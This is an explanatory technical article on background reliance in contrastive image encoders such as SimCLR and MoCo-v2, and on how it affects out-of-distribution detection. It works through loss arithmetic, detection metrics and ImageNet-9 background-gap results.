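# Background reliance in contrastive image models and its effect on out-of-distribution detection

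## What are contrastive learning, out-of-distribution detection and spurious backgrounds?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising images that differ in kind from those a model was trained on. For example, a detector trained on photographs of waterbirds should flag a photograph of a boat on a lake. It may well fail to, because nearly all the birds in its training photographs had water around them. If the detector's output depends on the water as much as on the bird, it will treat the boat photograph as in-distribution.

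Ming, Yin and Li (2021) used this example to introduce the problem in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and tested it on a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) had made Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or forest. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, a waterbird appears on water or a landbird on land. Ming and colleagues tested a network trained on images labeled as waterbirds or landbirds. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, but the network can still come to rely on backgrounds, because two altered copies of one photograph usually share their background.

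### From a photograph to a representation

SimCLR is the best-known form of contrastive learning for images. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained it mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object, without using the class labels. Two later detectors, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) and *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), build on SimCLR.

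Given a photograph of a mallard on a pond, the training program makes two randomly altered copies, called *views*. Each view is a random crop enlarged back to full size with its colours shifted, and it may also be mirrored or blurred. Guille-Escuret and colleagues let a crop keep between 8% and 100% of the picture, so one view might show the mallard's head and some reeds, and the other its tail and a stretch of pond.

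Each view then passes through the *encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the *representation*. Chen and colleagues mostly used ResNet-50, a standard image network of 50 layers, whose representation $h$ has 2,048 entries. A much smaller network, the *projection head*, turns $h$ into a list $z$ of 128 numbers. Training compares these shorter lists by their cosine similarity:

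$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The two views of the mallard form a *positive pair*. Either of them forms a *negative pair* with each view of every other photograph in the same batch, the group of photographs that the program handles at one step. Views of a different mallard count as negatives too, since without labels the program cannot tell that the two birds belong together. (Where labels exist, a variant treats all images of one class as positives. Tack and colleagues used that variant as well, for a labelled version of their detector.)

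The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a view $i$ whose partner is view $j$, it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where:

- $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the projection head's outputs for views $i$, $j$ and $k$;
- $k$ runs over every view in the batch except $i$ itself. A batch of $N$ photographs has $2N$ views, so the sum covers the partner $j$ and $2(N-1)$ negatives;
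- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive constant that sets how much a difference in similarity counts;
- $\exp$ is the exponential function and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. When view $i$ is far more similar to its partner than to any other view, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce the average loss over all positive pairs, with each pair taken in both orders.

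This is the InfoNCE loss. The name comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which treats the task as classifying which sample in a set is the positive. Chen and colleagues called their version NT-Xent, and papers use both names. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, still describe InfoNCE as the standard contrastive objective. They read the fraction as the probability that the positive wins a contest against the negatives, and argue that the formula models this contest poorly for the negatives most similar to the given view.

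In a small invented example, a batch holds two photographs, the mallard and a car, so each view has one partner and two negatives. For one mallard view, the similarity to its partner is 0.8 and the similarities to the two car views are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.992 and the loss is 0.008, which leaves almost nothing to learn. If the first car similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the fraction drops to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31, about forty times as much. At a low temperature, then, most of the loss comes from the negatives that are hardest to tell apart from the positive. Large batches contain more of these negatives. With 8,192 photographs, the largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

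After training, researchers usually discard the projection head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier was more than 10 percentage points more accurate when it used the encoder's output $h$ instead of the head's output $z$. They suspected that the loss causes $z$ to lose information about whatever the alterations change, such as colour or orientation, even when a later task could use it. They tested this by adding random rotations to the training, then having a small network predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. The network was right 67.6% of the time from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, where chance is 25%. For detection, Guille-Escuret and colleagues drop the head and use $h$, while Tack and colleagues compute their score from the head's output.

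Contrastive training drew attention because its encoders performed well on tasks they had no labels for. In 2020, a simple classifier on top of Chen and colleagues' largest encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout. That success led Tack and colleagues to try such encoders for out-of-distribution detection. They warned that detection, which separates all the familiar classes from everything else, may need different representations from classification, which separates those classes from one another.

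### Detection as a score and a threshold

*In-distribution* (ID) images are of the kind the model was trained on, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) images are of another kind. A detector computes a *detection score* $S(x)$ for each test image $x$, accepts the image as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers, including *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), reverse the score so that a high value means OOD.

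The score might be a classifier's confidence in its prediction, or the closeness of an image's representation to those of the training images. Both are substitutes for the probability of the image under the distribution that produced the training photographs, because, as Tack and colleagues point out, modelling that distribution directly is infeasible in most cases. The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, which requires no OOD images.

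Two measures of performance dominate the literature, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the common ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define them in the way most later papers follow:

- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD image. It needs no threshold. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.
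- **FPR95** is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. A false positive here is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image that the detector classifies as in-distribution.

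Ten made-up scores are enough to compute both. Suppose that the detector has learned from waterbirds and landbirds:

| Image | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | ID | 0.95 |
| Mallard on a pond | ID | 0.90 |
| Cormorant on a lake | ID | 0.80 |
| Boat on a lake | OOD | 0.75 |
| Woodpecker in a forest | ID | 0.70 |
| Bamboo forest, no bird | OOD | 0.50 |
| Duck on a forest path | ID | 0.40 |
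| Cat on a sofa | OOD | 0.30 |
| House number | OOD | 0.20 |
| Car in a garage | OOD | 0.10 |

AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image ranks above the OOD image. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The boat ranks above the woodpecker and the duck, and the bamboo forest ranks above the duck. The ID image ranks higher in the other 22 pairs, so AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

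FPR95 uses the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the birds. Four of the five birds would be only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which puts the threshold at the duck's score, 0.40. Two of the five OOD images, the boat and the bamboo forest, score at least 0.40, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

If the duck's score falls to 0.15 and the other scores stay the same, the cat and the house number also score higher than the duck, and AUROC drops 8 points to 20/25, or 80%. The threshold must fall to 0.15 to include the duck. Four of the five OOD images are then accepted too, so FPR95 doubles from 40% to 80%. In a real test set with thousands of images, no single image has this much effect, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the ID images with the lowest scores.

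For this reason, a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on crops from another collection. The simplest score, the network's own confidence, had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%. Their improved method raised AUROC to 99.1% and cut FPR95 to 4.3%. Even so, the same detector is often best on both measures. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR95 on eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

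A score computed from an encoder's representation can only use the information the representation contains. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tried to detect dogs by how far their representations lay from the training data. AUROC was 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any features that separate cats from dogs, so the representations of cats and dogs overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that being far from the training data is not the same as being OOD. Their network learned from labels, but the same limit applies to any encoder.

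### Core features, spurious features and spurious OOD

The features an encoder extracts from a photograph of a duck may belong to the duck or to its surroundings. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define *core features* as visual features that are always part of the object, and *spurious features* as those that are likely to occur with the object without being part of it. For a waterbird, the shape of the beak is a core feature and the water is a spurious one. Spurious features can still be informative. Because water is good evidence for a waterbird in most photographs, a network that relies on it will do well on any test that resembles its training data, but it can fail when the surroundings change. Singla and Feizi mention a network that learned to tell cows from camels but failed on cows standing on a beach, because most of the cows in its training images stood on green pasture.

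Backgrounds are the most common example of spurious features, but there are others. Singla and Feizi also give the example of fingers, which tend to appear in pictures of the class "band aid". Ming and colleagues ran some of their tests on portraits of celebrities in which most people with grey hair are men, so gender is a spurious feature for hair colour. *Background reliance* is the degree to which a representation or prediction depends on the image's background.

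Singla and Feizi studied how often a network uses features of this kind. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a label-trained network's prediction. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged what it responded to. They judged that 160 of the 1,160 features responded to the background or a separate object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature. The classes were drawn from the easiest and hardest in ImageNet, so these proportions may not hold for all 1,000.

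These two definitions let us divide OOD images by what they share with the training data. A *spurious OOD* image has the spurious features of the training data but none of its core features, like the boat on the lake for a model trained only on birds. A *non-spurious OOD* image has neither, like Ming and colleagues' example of a cat indoors. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division for a model trained on dogs, wolves and foxes, where the dogs are usually on grass. A cat on grass is then spurious OOD, and a cat on a laptop is non-spurious OOD.

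The cat example also shows that "none of its core features" is an idealisation, since cats and dogs both have fur, four legs and a tail. Whether an OOD image counts as spurious or non-spurious always depends on the training data. For a model trained on furniture in living rooms, the boat on the lake is non-spurious OOD, and a cat on a sofa is the harder case.

Spurious features can make a detector wrongly accept some images and wrongly reject others. Zohrabi and colleagues describe how a model biased towards the background may assign high confidence to a spurious OOD image and low confidence to a familiar object in an unusual setting. In the made-up table above, the boat on the lake scores 0.75 and the duck on the forest path scores 0.40, so no threshold can accept the duck and reject the boat.

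### Detection and generalisation

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for two problems, and results on one are easy to mistake for results on the other. *OOD detection*, as described so far, means flagging new kinds of object, such as the boat, instead of giving them a label. *OOD generalisation* means classifying known kinds of object correctly under new conditions, such as a gull on a city street when every gull in the training data was at sea.

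Researchers call the change in the first case *covariate shift* and in the second *semantic shift*. Under covariate shift the correct label stays available and something else about the image changes, for example when photographs give way to cartoons. Under semantic shift the object belongs to a class the model has never met, and no label it could give would be right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with a system that meets an unknown bicycle on one occasion and familiar objects at night on another. It treats the two shifts as independent axes, so that an image can lie anywhere along either of them. Applied to the bird model, this gives four combinations:

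| | Background familiar from training | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object** | Gull at sea: ordinary ID image | Gull on a city street: a test of generalisation |
| **New object** | Boat on a lake: spurious OOD | Cat on a sofa: non-spurious OOD |

You can usually tell which problem a paper is about from the measure it reports. AUROC and FPR95 normally measure detection. *The Best of Both Worlds* deals with both problems, and uses "OOD accuracy" to mean the share of correct labels under covariate shift.

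Waterbirds has been used to test both classification and out-of-distribution detection. Sagawa and colleagues built it to test classification. A label-trained ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of their test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This is strong evidence of background reliance, but it doesn't measure detection, because every test image showed one of the two known types of bird. Ming and colleagues turned the dataset into a detection test by adding images without waterbirds or landbirds.

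*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a matched pair of ImageNet test sets, one for generalisation and one for detection. The generalisation set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 difficult photographs of known ImageNet classes, of which a label-trained network of the time classified about 2% correctly. The detection set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images that show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes but that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. Because ImageNet-O includes only images that fooled a label-trained network, a poor result on it reflects performance on hard cases more than on the average unfamiliar picture.

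A different kind of detection test uses iNaturalist, a collection of 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 plant and animal species. *MOS* (2021) draws a test set of 10,000 images from it, covering 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet, without selecting for images that had fooled a network. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested their contrastive detector on both ImageNet-O and the iNaturalist plants, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

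## Why does contrastive training reward background features?

The contrastive loss is low when the encoder represents two views of the same photograph much more similarly than views of different photographs, regardless of which features it uses to do so. For a photograph of a mallard on a pond, encoding the beak can lower the loss, because both views may show the beak and most other photographs don't. Encoding the pond can lower it too, and a random crop is more likely to contain some of the pond than the beak.

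Suppose that an encoder extracts only the background. Take one view of the mallard, a temperature of 0.1 and 1,000 negatives, none of which shows a pond. The partner view shows the same pond, so its similarity to the first view is 0.9, while every negative has a similarity of 0. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.1}}{e^{0.9/0.1}+1000\,e^{0}} = -\log\frac{8103}{9103}\approx 0.12$$

The fraction is 89%, so the encoder identifies the matching view with high confidence without extracting anything about the bird. Learning features of the bird as well might make the two views more similar, but even a perfect similarity of 1 would only lower the loss to 0.04.

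Now replace one of the negatives with a boat on a similar pond. The encoder gives the boat a similarity of 0.9 as well, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{8103}{8103+8103+999}\approx 0.75$$

This is close to 0.69, the loss for guessing at random between two candidates. To lower it, the model has to use a feature that the mallard's two views share and the boat photograph lacks, such as the bird. If using the bird cuts the boat's similarity to 0.45, the loss falls back to 0.13. In this example, nearly all the pressure to learn the object comes from negatives with the same background.

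### What the standard augmentations leave of a background

The shortcut works only if the background survives the alterations that turn a photograph into two views. SimCLR and its successors use much the same set of alterations:

| Augmentation | What it changes | What the two views still share of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, enlarged | Which part of the scene is visible, and its scale | Colours, textures and the kind of place, often even when the crops don't overlap |
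| Horizontal flip | Left and right | Everything except the direction of the layout |
| Colour change | Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | Textures and layout, such as ripples, reeds and a shoreline |
| Greyscale | All hue | Textures, layout and the pattern of light and dark |
| Blur | Fine texture | Colours, large shapes and layout |

These operations all treat the image as a whole, without distinguishing the object from its background. A blur, for example, softens a mallard and the pond around it equally. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) criticize the standard augmentations for this in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*.

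Cropping can also remove the object entirely. If the mallard fills a tenth of the photograph, a crop that keeps 8% of the picture can easily miss it. The loss still pulls that crop's features towards those of its partner. If one view shows only reeds and the other shows the bird on the water, the two share only the scene. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, call the result scene bias. In their example, pulling together crops of a zebra and of the safari plain beside it makes the features of the two hard to tell apart.

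Crops taken from places further apart share less, up to a point. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained encoders on pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs, with the second patch shifted 64 to 384 pixels both across and down. The accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder rose as the shift increased to 128 pixels, then fell. The paper concludes that good views share the information a later task needs and as little else as possible. For recognising birds, that would mean two views with the same bird and different surroundings, which none of the augmentations in the table can produce.

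Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone. Randomly changing the colours during training removes this shortcut and makes SimCLR's representations much better for recognising objects. However, the encoder can still match crops by background features such as ripples and reeds.

### How easy features suppress harder ones

Two views often share both the bird and the pond. An encoder could learn both, but it may learn one and ignore the other, which researchers call *feature suppression*. Tian and colleagues observed this in artificial videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background picture. They found that the encoder lost the digit's class and position when the two views shared the background, which they describe as a "shortcut".

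*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) reports the most systematic experiments, which used datasets with controllable competing features. In one dataset, each ImageNet photograph was overlaid with nine copies of a handwritten digit, always in the same positions, so that most crops would contain a digit. As the number of different digit images used across the dataset grew, the digit became a better way to tell photographs apart. The encoder's representations became more useful for recognising digits and much less useful for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained with labels on the same pictures was hardly affected.

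In another dataset, each image held two digits on a blank canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. At a temperature of 0.2, a classifier using SimCLR's representations recognised the small digit 98.7% of the time when both digits were the same size. Its accuracy was 87.5% when the other digit was 50 pixels wide and only 24.9% at 60 pixels, not far above the 16.6% for an untrained network. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 delayed the drop, but accuracy still fell to 39.9% at 80 pixels. When the network was trained with labels, accuracy on the small digit stayed at about 99% at every size. A small bird in a wide landscape is similar to the small digit beside a large one, although a landscape is less compact than a digit.

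In their most extreme test, Chen, Luo and Li added channels to each image beyond red, green and blue. These held a few random bits, repeated at every pixel and unchanged by the augmentations. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Real backgrounds are harder to pick up because cropping and colour changes alter them, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. The experiments show that suppression can happen and what makes it worse, but not how much of it happens with ordinary photographs.

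One explanation is that training gets stuck. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that the loss has many local minima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, where the encoder has discarded much of the input. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that this cannot be the full explanation. They prove that, with an unlimited number of negatives, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring any given feature, so better optimisation alone might not solve the problem.

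The argument assumes that an image has several independent features, each distributed evenly over a sphere with as many dimensions as the representation. The loss is lowest when all views of an image have the same representation and the representations of different images spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that copies one feature and ignores the rest meets both conditions. If the bird and the pond were two such features, an encoder that represented only the bird would have exactly the same loss as one that represented only the pond.

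Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten options for each. Encoders with a lower loss were better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that an encoder is learning the object.

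Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that when several solutions have the same loss, the training procedure's bias towards simple solutions determines which one it reaches. They analysed a linear encoder with a variant of the contrastive loss, on data where each example combines features that matter for its class with one that doesn't, such as a dog or cat against a background of grass or forest. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights suppresses class features if the representation has too few dimensions. Even with enough dimensions, it suppresses them if the augmentations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. Random crops of a photo of a small bird fit this second condition, since they often lose the bird but seldom the whole scene.

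Networks trained on labels also have a version of this problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a simple nonlinear task, that a spurious feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it. The spurious feature always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

### Why an unaltered background counts as content

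A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, describes what contrastive learning keeps under ideal conditions. They suppose that a set of hidden factors generates each image, and divide these into *content* $c$, which is always the same in both views, and *style* $s$, which may change. An image is $x = f(c, s)$ and its altered copy is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, where $f$ is the process that turns factors into pixels. The theorem assumes that:

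- $f$ is smooth and reversible, so an image determines its factors;
- the factors vary continuously, and essentially every combination of values can occur;
- an augmentation never changes the content;
- every style factor has some chance of changing, and can then take any value in some range around its original one.

The factors need not be independent, so a waterbird may well make water more likely. The encoder $g$ has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

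$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of an image and its altered copy. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the representations spread out. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are very many negatives.

Under these assumptions, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some reversible function $h$, so its representation contains all the content and none of the style. If the output depended on style, the two copies would sometimes get different representations and the first term would be above zero. Encoding content adds nothing to that term, and keeping all of it gives the representations the greatest spread.

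Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of augmentations determines which factors are content and which are style. The definition of content does not refer to the subject of the photograph. With the standard augmentations, the pond's hue is style, but its presence is content, like the bird's species. An encoder that satisfied the theorem perfectly would therefore preserve both the presence of the pond and the species of the bird.

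Real encoders can fall short of this and keep the background while losing the object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under coloured lights and against a coloured background. They trained encoders with different augmentations, then tried to predict the original factors from the representations. A score of 1 means perfect prediction:

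| Views made by | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour change | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour change | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour change | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The class should have counted as content in every row, yet with small crops alone the score was no better than guessing among seven classes. Adding colour changes reversed the result. But these backgrounds differed only in hue, so changing the colours removed everything that distinguished them. In a photograph of a pond, the ripples and reeds would still be visible after the colours changed.

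The theorem and the proof by Robinson and colleagues lead to different conclusions because the representation has a different amount of room in each. In the theorem, the encoder keeps all the content because the representation has exactly enough dimensions for it, and leaving something out would reduce the spread. In the proof, the encoder can drop any feature because a single feature can fill the whole representation. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder fewer outputs than there were content factors, it learned a mixture that held only part of the content. Nobody knows how many content factors an ordinary photograph has, so it is hard to say which case applies to SimCLR's list of 128 numbers.

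Even an encoder that keeps all the information may mix the object with its background, because the theorem recovers content only as a block. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of two encoders, one that records a shape's horizontal and vertical positions and one that records their sum and difference. Both hold the same information, but moving the shape sideways changes one number in the first encoder and two in the second. Similarly, each entry of a bird encoder's representation might mix the beak with the water. Smith proves that augmentations can prevent this mixing if they vary the factors by recorded amounts that differ from image to image, and if each factor responds differently to those amounts. His image experiments used simple shapes with known factors and augmentations designed around those factors, but nobody has such precise control over the background of a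 photograph.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about factors that never change. They prove that contrastive learning recovers the distances between images in the space of hidden factors only if views of any one image can reach every region of that space where images occur. Standard augmentations fall far short of this condition, since they never turn a pond into a forest or a mallard into a car. When the condition fails, an encoder that distorts the distances can have a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them, and more data doesn't help. What the encoder learns then depends more on its architecture, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. The proofs assume that the hidden factors lie on a sphere and that a simple rule generates the views. *Position* (2025), a critique of this branch of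 theory, had already objected that such models cannot represent heavy cropping, the augmentation that matters most for backgrounds.

*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives a bound on classification error that depends on the quality of the augmentations as well as the contrastive loss. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains how training without labels can group images of the same class. Crops of two mallards may look nearly the same, and such overlaps link the photographs and gradually bring the class together. Backgrounds can also link photographs of different classes. A crop of open water from a mallard photograph may be almost identical to one from a boat photograph. The loss pushes the two crops apart as negatives, but no encoder can give identical crops different representations.

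### Can a large pool of negatives discourage the shortcut?

In the worked example, one photograph of a boat on a similar pond was enough to make the background-only encoder fail. Large pools of negatives, like the 16,382 in SimCLR's largest batches, should contain many such photographs. MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, keeps a queue of representations from earlier batches to use as negatives, so its pool can be larger than its batch. If one photograph in 1,000 has a background that the encoder cannot distinguish from the mallard's pond, a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one match. SimCLR's largest pool would contain about 16, which would raise the background-only encoder's loss from 1.1 to 2.9.

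Robinson and colleagues support this with a proof that if the positive pair and all the negatives share certain features, any encoder that minimises the loss ignores those features. Ryali and colleagues exploit this by deliberately making negatives with matching backgrounds. In experiments on Trifeature, encoders trained with easy negatives or a high temperature represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Hard negatives or a low temperature improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

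To avoid that trade-off, Robinson and colleagues made the task harder in another way, by subtracting a small amount from the positive's similarity and adding the same amount to each negative's. When that amount is 0.1, the loss of the background-only encoder in the worked example rises from 0.12 to 0.65, even though no negative shares the positive's background. On Trifeature, training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one simultaneously improved the prediction of colour, shape and texture. The researchers did not test the method on backgrounds specifically.

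However, the backgrounds of ordinary photographs rarely match exactly. Two ponds differ in their reeds, banks and light, and an encoder can use those differences instead of the bird. If doing so lowers the boat's similarity from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.16, which removes most of the incentive to learn the bird. A large pool of negatives may therefore stop an encoder from relying on "water" in general but still reward it for encoding the details of each pond. This applies even to a dataset like Waterbirds, where water backgrounds are common among the negatives.

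The experiments with random bits also suggest that larger pools of negatives are a weak remedy. Chen, Luo and Li tried a range of batch sizes and a MoCo-style memory of earlier batches, and neither prevented the collapse. Ten random bits have 1,024 possible patterns, so a pool of 1,000 negatives contains about one match on average. Each additional bit doubles the number of patterns, so the pool must also double to contain a match. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

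## How much do contrastive models rely on backgrounds?

To measure background reliance in real photographs, researchers need to change the background while keeping the object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) introduced the ImageNet-9 dataset for this purpose, and most of the evidence on contrastive encoders comes from that dataset.

### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

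ImageNet-9 sorts 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each group has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. One percentage point of accuracy is about 40 of the 4,050 test images.

Many ImageNet photographs come with a box marked around the main object, and Xiao and colleagues used only photographs with exactly one box. They traced the object's outline with the GrabCut algorithm so they could cut it out and paste it elsewhere. To make a background without an object, they removed the whole box and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They avoided software that paints in missing regions because it might paint an insect into the hole in a picture of a flower. They also checked the test images by hand and threw out cut-outs that kept much of the old background.

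These pieces give eight versions of the test:

| Version | Object | Background | What accuracy on it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ordinary recognition |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | How well the background alone predicts the group |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with scenery | Unchanged | The same, without a conspicuous box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background plus the object's outline |
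| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Recognition from the object alone |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same group | Recognition with a helpful background |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random group | Recognition with an uninformative background |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next group in a fixed order | Recognition with a misleading background |

The *BG-Gap* is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same is the baseline because pasting itself damages the image, leaving rough edges and traces of the old background. A ResNet-50 trained with labels on all of ImageNet classified 96.2% of the Original images correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Of the 19.9-point drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, 13.9 points appear even when the new background comes from the object's own group, and the other 6.0 are the BG-Gap. The BG-Gap slightly understates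 the effect of the background, since about one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds matches the object's group by chance.

Label-trained networks use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues measured gaps of 6.0 to 13.6 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and the more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. When they trained networks only on pictures without objects, those networks still named the right group for 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. The right baseline for a contrastive encoder's gap is therefore a label-trained network's gap, not zero. All of these results concern classification, not out-of-distribution detection, because every object in ImageNet-9 belongs to one of the nine known groups.

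### Three encoders trained without labels

Ryali and colleagues ran the test on encoders from three *self-supervised* methods, meaning methods that train without labels. All three used ResNet-50, learned from ImageNet and compared different views of the same photograph, but the training task differed:

- **MoCo-v2** is contrastive in the sense used so far. It applies the InfoNCE loss, with a queue of 65,536 negatives.
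- **BYOL** has no negatives. One network learns to predict a second network's output for the other view, and the second network is a slowly moving average of the first.
- **SwAV** has no explicit negatives either. It groups views into clusters during training, and the encoder learns to predict from one view which cluster the other belongs to. It also adds six small, low-resolution crops of each photograph.

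For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 with labels. The table gives the results in percent and the gaps in percentage points. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs.

| Model | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | 90 | 76.4 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| MoCo-v2 | 220 | 67.7 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| SwAV | 100 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
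| BYOL | 300 | 72.7 | 86.2 | 79.6 | 6.6 |

MoCo-v2's gap is 3.8 points larger than the label-trained network's, as we would expect if contrastive learning makes background reliance worse than training with labels does. But SwAV, which doesn't use negatives, has almost the same gap as MoCo-v2, so the cause may be something the two methods share. Training without labels doesn't always produce a large gap. BYOL's gap is 0.7 points smaller than the label-trained network's, but that is a difference of only about 28 images, so it is best to treat the two as equal. The label-trained ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues tested had a smaller gap than either.

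Some of MoCo-v2's larger gap may reflect a weaker encoder, since it had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the four. Encoder strength can't explain the difference between SwAV and BYOL, whose gaps differ by 4.3 points even though their ImageNet accuracies are only half a point apart. The methods also differ in batch size, number of epochs and cropping, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. SwAV's small crops are a possible cause, because a small crop is more likely to miss the object, but this experiment did not test them separately.

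MoCo-v2's gap seems to come from difficulty recognising objects without their backgrounds, which would make its predictions easier for a background to change. On the Only-FG version of ImageNet-9, where the object stands on black, it scored 74.4%, against 86.8% for the label-trained network. It was no better at naming the group from the background, scoring 14.8% against 16.3% on Only-BG-T, where the scenery hides the object. Some of the 12-point difference on Only-FG may come from the black background, which is unusual in photographs.

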